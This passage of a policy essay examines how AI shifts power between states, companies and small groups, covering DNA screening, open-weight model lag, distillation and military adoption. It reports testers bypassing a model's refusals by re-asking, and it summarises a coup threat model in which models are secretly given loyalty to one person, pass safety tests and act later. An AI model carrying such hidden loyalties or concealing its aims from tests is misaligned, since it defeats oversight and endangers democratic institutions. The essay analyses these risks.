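Congress could close some of these gaps. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill. In June, researchers, technologists and former officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (GEN, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

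*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could also lead foreign companies to adopt screening, without any treaty, to keep access to the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have similar efforts under way.

Incomplete coverage matters because attackers can choose their supplier. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent screened, and 90 percent of those recognised a particular dangerous order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 72 percent chance of being caught, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid detection every time. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) therefore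 also includes the goal of keeping that information from attackers.

AI is also making screening harder, because biological design tools can produce sequences that differ from anything on a list of known dangers. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one possible response, a Google DeepMind method that gives AI-designed proteins a hidden mark that DNA suppliers could look for. The method is only a proof of concept, and it helps only if the design tool adds the mark.

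Benchtop DNA synthesizers may also weaken the bottleneck. The Institute for Progress' *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* says they could become far more capable and easier to get. It proposes building in screening that can work even on machines without an internet connection.

A state's weapons scientists, who may work at a real research institute, can also pass customer checks more easily than a lone attacker can. Screening is therefore more likely to preserve states' advantage over non-state actors than to restrain states.

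### Using the time before a capability spreads

Controls on AI models can also give governments time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that governments should plan for that time to run out. She was responding to Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely.

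Toner objects that although the most capable model keeps getting more expensive to build, the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A novice who wants help with a known pathogen needs only a model that is good enough for that task. To keep such models out of reach, governments would have to watch more and more people and computers. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

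Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when the first model gains a dangerous ability and when such models become widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples include helping power and water companies improve their security, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many diseases. She says she is not an expert in these fields and offers the list only as an illustration. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had made a similar case for adapting society as well as restricting what models can do.

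Toner supports modest delays in the open release of new abilities because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts and uplift trials would also lengthen it by giving earlier warning. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

The new DNA policy shows how easily that time can run out. According to Toner, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. The White House issued its policy 15 months after the deadline in the president's own executive order, and the rules take full effect 11 months after that, more than two years past the deadline. Even then, private buyers will be exempt. Advance warning didn't guarantee action in software either, since PHP's maintainers had known for two years about the flaws behind the October emergency.

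Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a way to make already widespread models much more dangerous. Preparation would be hardest against a recipe for ruin, because nobody can design a specific defence against an unforeseen method. General measures such as protective equipment and faster vaccine production would help against an unexpected disease, but not against easy nukes.

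## Do states and large firms gain more from the same AI?

Power over an opponent is relative. If an armed group and the army it fights both double their strength, the group is no better placed against the army than before. We can therefore conclude little about the balance of power from evidence that AI helps hackers, insurgents or weapons developers until we know what it does for their opponents.

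A simple way to model a struggle is to assume that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' total effective resources, meaning money, people and equipment, adjusted for how well the side uses them. A rival with 1 unit against a state's 100 has a chance of 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. AI could change that chance or leave it alone:

| AI multiplies the rival's resources by | AI multiplies the state's resources by | Rival's chance |
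|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 1 (no AI) | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.2% |

The rival's chance depends only on how its multiplier compares with the state's. It would need a multiplier 100 times as large as the state's to have an even chance. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real multipliers.

Either large organisations or small groups could plausibly gain more from the same AI. A group with no engineers gains a lot from AI that can do engineering work, while a defence ministry that already has thousands of engineers may gain little. But the ministry can also use AI with satellite pictures, intercepted calls and laboratories that the group doesn't have.

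The model suits a long war better than a single act of destruction, for which the attacker only needs enough resources to carry it out. Suppose an attack takes 5 units. A rival that grows from 1 unit to 10 becomes able to attempt it, even if the state has grown from 100 to 1,000 in the same period. A state also has to spread its resources across many targets. If it divides 100 units equally among 200 targets, each is protected by half a unit, and a rival that concentrates its single unit on one of them has a 67 percent chance of winning there. AI could therefore leave the likely winner of every war unchanged and still increase the number of people able to do serious damage.

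### Who reaches a new capability first

When AI gets cheaper to build, small actors can afford more of it, but so can the leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown call these the access effect and the performance effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect is that training a model to a given level costs less over time, so more actors can do it. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the actors with the biggest budgets keep reaching levels that nobody has reached before.

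Training a system to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips were doubling their performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms were halving the computation needed every nine months. Together, those trends would cut the cost by a factor of about 160 over four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

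Suppose training costs fall tenfold every two years and a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train. After two years, a medium-sized company can train an equivalent for $10 million. After six years, an equivalent costs $100,000, which a small group might afford. The small group can then match what the leader had six years earlier, but a company that still spends $100 million gets a model that would have cost $100 billion at the original prices.

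Leading AI developers have also raised their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. The leading developers employ many of the best researchers and increasingly keep their methods secret.

Pilz and colleagues describe how the leaders' advantage shrinks when performance on a task reaches a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model is hardly more useful, and everyone else can catch up. Many dangerous tasks, such as Toner's example of making a known pathogen, may have a similar ceiling. But in a direct contest, such as trading shares or arguing a lawsuit, the side with even a slightly better model can keep winning.

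A leader in AI can also defend itself with better models than an attacker has, or with more copies of an equally good one, but this works better in some fields than in others. Pilz and colleagues note that even an excellent model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. Specialised biological models can also be cheap to build. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power that GPT-3 did, so the richest companies won't necessarily be the first to have every dangerous tool.

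### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Armed groups and criminals don't train their own frontier models. They use a company's model over the internet, where the company can cut them off, or download an open-weight one. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore roughly measures how long the leaders have a capability to themselves.

Several organisations have tried to measure this lag. *Open-weight models* collects the estimates that the research group Epoch AI has made since 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has evaluated Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested the same two models for hacking skill in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combined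 results from 17 benchmarks, some with private questions.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
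| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that some open-weight models look better than they are. Developers can train a model on public questions or very similar ones, but not on questions they have never seen. The longer estimates may therefore be more accurate for unfamiliar tasks.

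It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's newer figure for open-weight models is lower than the 6 to 10 months it had measured on hacking for models released during most of 2025. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the supposed American lead of 6 to 12 months had collapsed. But three months later, Epoch AI still found a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking, and the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, a different Chinese model.

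A lag of six months matters more when progress is fast. If ability at some task doubles every three months, an actor six months behind has a quarter of the leader's ability. If it doubles every year, that actor has about 70 percent. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had recorded, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would soon match them.

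AISI's tests also show what AI available to anyone can already do. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. A real network could be much harder to attack, because this one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but they got around this by asking again a few times.

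Outdated models can also be dangerous. Firefox's developers publish the code that fixes a flaw before most users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A criminal who can't get a frontier model can still use this method against anyone who hasn't updated.

Two actors with the same model are still unequal if one can afford to run it far more often. A full run of the simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Suppose each run had an independent 1 percent chance of breaking into a real company. An attacker with $1,000 could afford 21 runs and would have a 19 percent chance of getting in at least once. With $10,000, the chance would be 89 percent. An attacker with $1 million would be almost certain to get in, but after the first $20,000 or so, more runs against the same company would add little,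 and the rest of the money would be better spent on other targets.

### Withheld models and copied ones

Companies and governments can lengthen the lag by holding a model back. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 without its safeguards too great a hacking risk to release publicly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In June 2026, Anthropic released a version with safeguards, called Fable, and the US government restricted that too. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before everyone else. Several national security agencies, including the NSA, share the work of testing them.

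The order puts the US government ahead of almost everyone except the AI companies. A group that relies on open-weight models is already at least four months behind the best publicly available models, and the government's head start adds another month to the group's lag behind the government. How much the state gains depends on whether its agencies only test the models or also use them to look for flaws in their own and other countries' systems.

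The restrictions have a large gap because a White House framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities reportedly covers only certain closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. So the most careful American company faces more scrutiny than a developer that lets anyone download its model. Defenders of open models answer that everyone can also use them for protection. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, used GLM-5.2 during a breach of its own systems. A critic quoted in the same article thought this argument was overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

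A competitor can also shorten the lag by copying. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

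In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They named six companies and described copying as the core of the companies' strategy. They said the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams and sent requests through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies are neutral sources, since Anthropic competes with these companies and the agencies belong to a rival government. But Anthropic and the agencies agree on the method and on three of the companies.

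Copying at this scale takes engineers and a lot of computing power, so it mainly helps large companies catch up with larger ones. Small groups benefit later, if the company that did the copying publishes its model's parameters. A developer can't copy the answers of a model it can't use, which gives companies like Anthropic another reason to keep their best models private for a while. But this also makes most of the world's defenders wait.

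### Two possibilities for military AI

Armies need more than a good model to gain from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz analyzed AI using his theory of how military innovations spread. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which can be part of many weapons but are not weapons themselves. He described two ways AI's military uses might develop.

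In one path AI might follow, its important military uses are close to civilian ones. Companies all over the world then have a reason to develop the technology, and armies can buy or copy it quickly. Railways spread this way in the nineteenth century. They could move troops quickly, but merchants also wanted them for shipping goods, so many countries built dense networks and none kept an advantage for long. Horowitz expected that if AI followed this path, leading armies would have systems of about the same quality and would compete by building more of them.

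In the other, the uses that matter most have no civilian equivalent. A company might want software to recognise objects in photographs, but not software to run an entire battle while an enemy jams its signals and feeds it false data. Rivals would have to steal such a system or invent their own, as they did with stealth aircraft. The United States, China and Russia would then compete mainly with one another, and everyone else would fall behind. Horowitz thought very high computing costs could have a similar effect by pricing out all but the richest countries and companies.

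Eight years later, the technology itself looks more like the first possibility. Commercial companies make the best models, and Boko Haram, a Yemeni missile cell and the US Department of Defense have all used Claude. But the Department of Defense can connect a model to classified intelligence, aircraft and satellites, and an army that tests it against real electronic warfare learns things that no company publishes. So the model may spread quickly while the system around it does not. But Horowitz was writing about single-task software, and a model that can write other software may make parts of that system easier to copy than he expected.

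His first possibility helps smaller states more clearly than it helps armed groups. Australia and Israel have money but few people, so they have good reason to buy machines that do the work of soldiers. An insurgent group can usually find recruits more easily than it can buy a fleet of autonomous aircraft.

### Why large armies may be slow to use it

A state can have the best AI and still use it badly. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and saw aircraft mostly as a way to spot targets for the guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a floating airfield. Horowitz warned that the United States could make the same mistake with AI that Britain made with carriers.

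*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* predicts that AI will be harder to adopt where it threatens the people with the most status. Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to search drone video, was relatively easy to adopt because it didn't change what pilots and commanders were in charge of. Fighter pilots dominate the US Air Force, which has been hesitant about aircraft that don't need them. The US Navy's experimental X-47B drone could take off from a carrier and land on it by itself. Instead of developing it into an armed aircraft, the Navy funded a drone that refuels crewed jets.

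GovAI's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, by a former Army aviation officer, reports that AI plays a growing role in analyzing intelligence and helping commanders decide, but that physical systems such as autonomous drones will probably be harder to introduce, even though the Pentagon has ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. The paper also draws on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, whose army has had to adopt cheap drones while fighting for its survival.

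Small groups have fewer careers to protect, which may be why Boko Haram's factions reorganised around AI so quickly. In the contest model, an army that takes five years to adopt a tool has a multiplier of 1 until then, however good the tool is. But the delay helps a rival only if it can do something decisive in the meantime. AI may have made Boko Haram somewhat better at fighting, but the group has not overthrown the Nigerian state.

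Bureaucracy also hinders some parts of a government less than others. An intelligence service that already reads intercepted messages does not need a new kind of officer to read them faster, so states are more likely to gain early from AI in surveillance than on the battlefield.

### Repression and resistance

Governments that want to monitor their critics have usually lacked the staff to do it. *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, by Steve Feldstein and Shreya Joshi (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), argues that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency. Security forces can use it to search private messages, bank records, location data, drone footage and biometric scans much faster than by hand. As AI gets cheaper to run, poorer governments can do this too, which the essay calls the "democratization" of repression.

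Here the falling price of information that Nye describes has the opposite effect. An activist can use the same model as the police to connect scattered clues about a person, as the French-speaking hacker in Anthropic's report did. But the activist has to steal bank and phone records or rely on public information, while the police can demand a suspect's records and arrest whoever they identify.

Feldstein and Joshi support their argument with an index of digital repression. The average country's score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, an increase of a third. China, Russia and Myanmar became more repressive, and so did countries with low scores, such as Italy, Argentina and the United States.

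The index is better evidence that repression grew than that AI caused the growth. It includes internet shutdowns and censorship, and a government can switch off a network without AI. Elected leaders in several countries also turned against democratic norms in the same years. To separate AI's contribution, researchers would need to compare governments that bought AI surveillance with similar ones that did not.

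The essay also gives examples of successful resistance. Opponents of Hungary's government exposed corruption and reached voters outside the state-controlled media, which helped defeat a powerful leader in an election. Young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh organised through social media and forced their leaders from office. These cases show that governments with modern surveillance can still lose. But the protesters mainly used smartphones and social networks, so they aren't evidence that AI helps citizens as much as it helps the police.

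They also show that using surveillance to identify protesters is of limited use to these governments if there are too many to arrest. It is also of limited use if soldiers refuse to shoot at the protesters, though that protection depends on the soldiers being human.

### Coups that need fewer people

Every dictator so far has relied on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, hacking and designing weapons could remove this dependence and let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

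They describe three ways it could happen:

- A head of state or general could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Autonomous weapons would be the most dangerous case.
- The head of an AI company could have its AI secretly build loyalty to that person into the next generation of models. Those models would pass their safety tests, enter the army or civil service, and act only later.
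- A few officials or executives could have sole use of a much more capable model for long enough to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

A plot that needs fewer helpers is less likely to be exposed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coup needs 50 officers and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that none of them does is about 0.5 percent. If AI reduces the number of officers needed to five, that chance rises to about 59 percent. A lone terrorist who asks a chatbot instead of an accomplice also lowers the risk of exposure, but a president or general starts with access to an army.

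The argument is a forecast, and no coup of this kind has happened. Its weakest point is the need to build and deploy enough armed robots to replace an army, since militaries have been slow to accept even drones. Davidson and colleagues expect competition with rival countries to overcome that caution. They also describe a slower route that needs no robots, in which a leader uses loyal AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda until elections stop mattering. The rise in digital repression makes this route easier to imagine, though such repression falls well short of a coup.

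If Davidson and colleagues are right, efforts to keep powerful AI away from terrorists could create a different danger. Limiting a model to fewer people makes it harder for a terrorist to get, but easier for those few to misuse together. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share their best systems with several independent institutions, check models for hidden loyalties and enforce rules on their own leaders' use. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. None of this requires publishing a model's parameters, so a court, a parliament and a rival company could all have access without a terrorist having it too.

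### AI companies as a rival to the state

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also non-state actors, and they are far richer than any armed group. If AI moves power away from governments, these companies are the most obvious recipients. They get each new capability before their own governments do, and they decide which scientists, hackers and foreign countries may use it.

Large firms also bargain with governments. According to a commentary from Fudan University, Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025 that made Claude the first frontier model on American classified networks. The company prohibited the government from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or building it into fully autonomous weapons. Arms manufacturers don't usually restrict how an army uses their products. Anthropic could try to because the department wanted Claude and had few alternatives,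 but a customer that large can also take its money to a competitor.

Some of the companies' power comes from what they know. Governments have traditionally led in codebreaking, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the NSA urged "immediate" upgrades to cryptography because of discoveries by OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House said that same week that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA may have known more than it revealed, since it has strong reasons to keep such things secret, but the companies' discoveries still led it to change its public advice.

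Companies cannot make or enforce law. The US government restricted Fable within days of its release, and no AI company could do anything comparable to the government. Some company leaders have asked for more government control of this kind. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports Amodei's view that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. Such a rule would limit Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic.

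The government has so far preferred agreements to laws. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on safety controls, audits and oversight by their boards. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. A Reuters story, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted in December:

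| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring their models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and aim for an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the accord does not give the government a new legal power to punish a company that misses a deadline. But calling the accord voluntary may understate the pressure on them, because a company that has watched the government restrict a competitor's model has good reason to cooperate.

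Three proposals in Congress would give the government firmer powers, and none has become law. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before any advanced model is released |
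| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. If so, the US government already has more control over releases than the word "voluntary" suggests, but that control depends on one president's wishes and the companies' cooperation. The SAFE AI Act, which would go furthest, would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. Eighteen months is about two to four times the present lag of open-weight models, so by the time the rules applied, anyone might be able to download models better than the ones that prompted the rules.

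The act's inspectors would also need the expertise to understand what they were inspecting, and in this case, unusually, the state is short of it. A government that can't hire enough experts will have to rely on the companies' own account of their models, whatever its legal powers.

Most other governments have much less influence over these companies than Washington does. A small country can ban an American model within its borders, but it can't order the developer to hand over a new one 30 days early. Its hospitals, banks and army may all depend on software that a foreign company or that company's home government could withdraw. China has large AI developers of its own, which gives it far more control. When a country has neither large developers of its own nor influence over foreign ones, power shifts from its government to foreign companies and the states that can command them.
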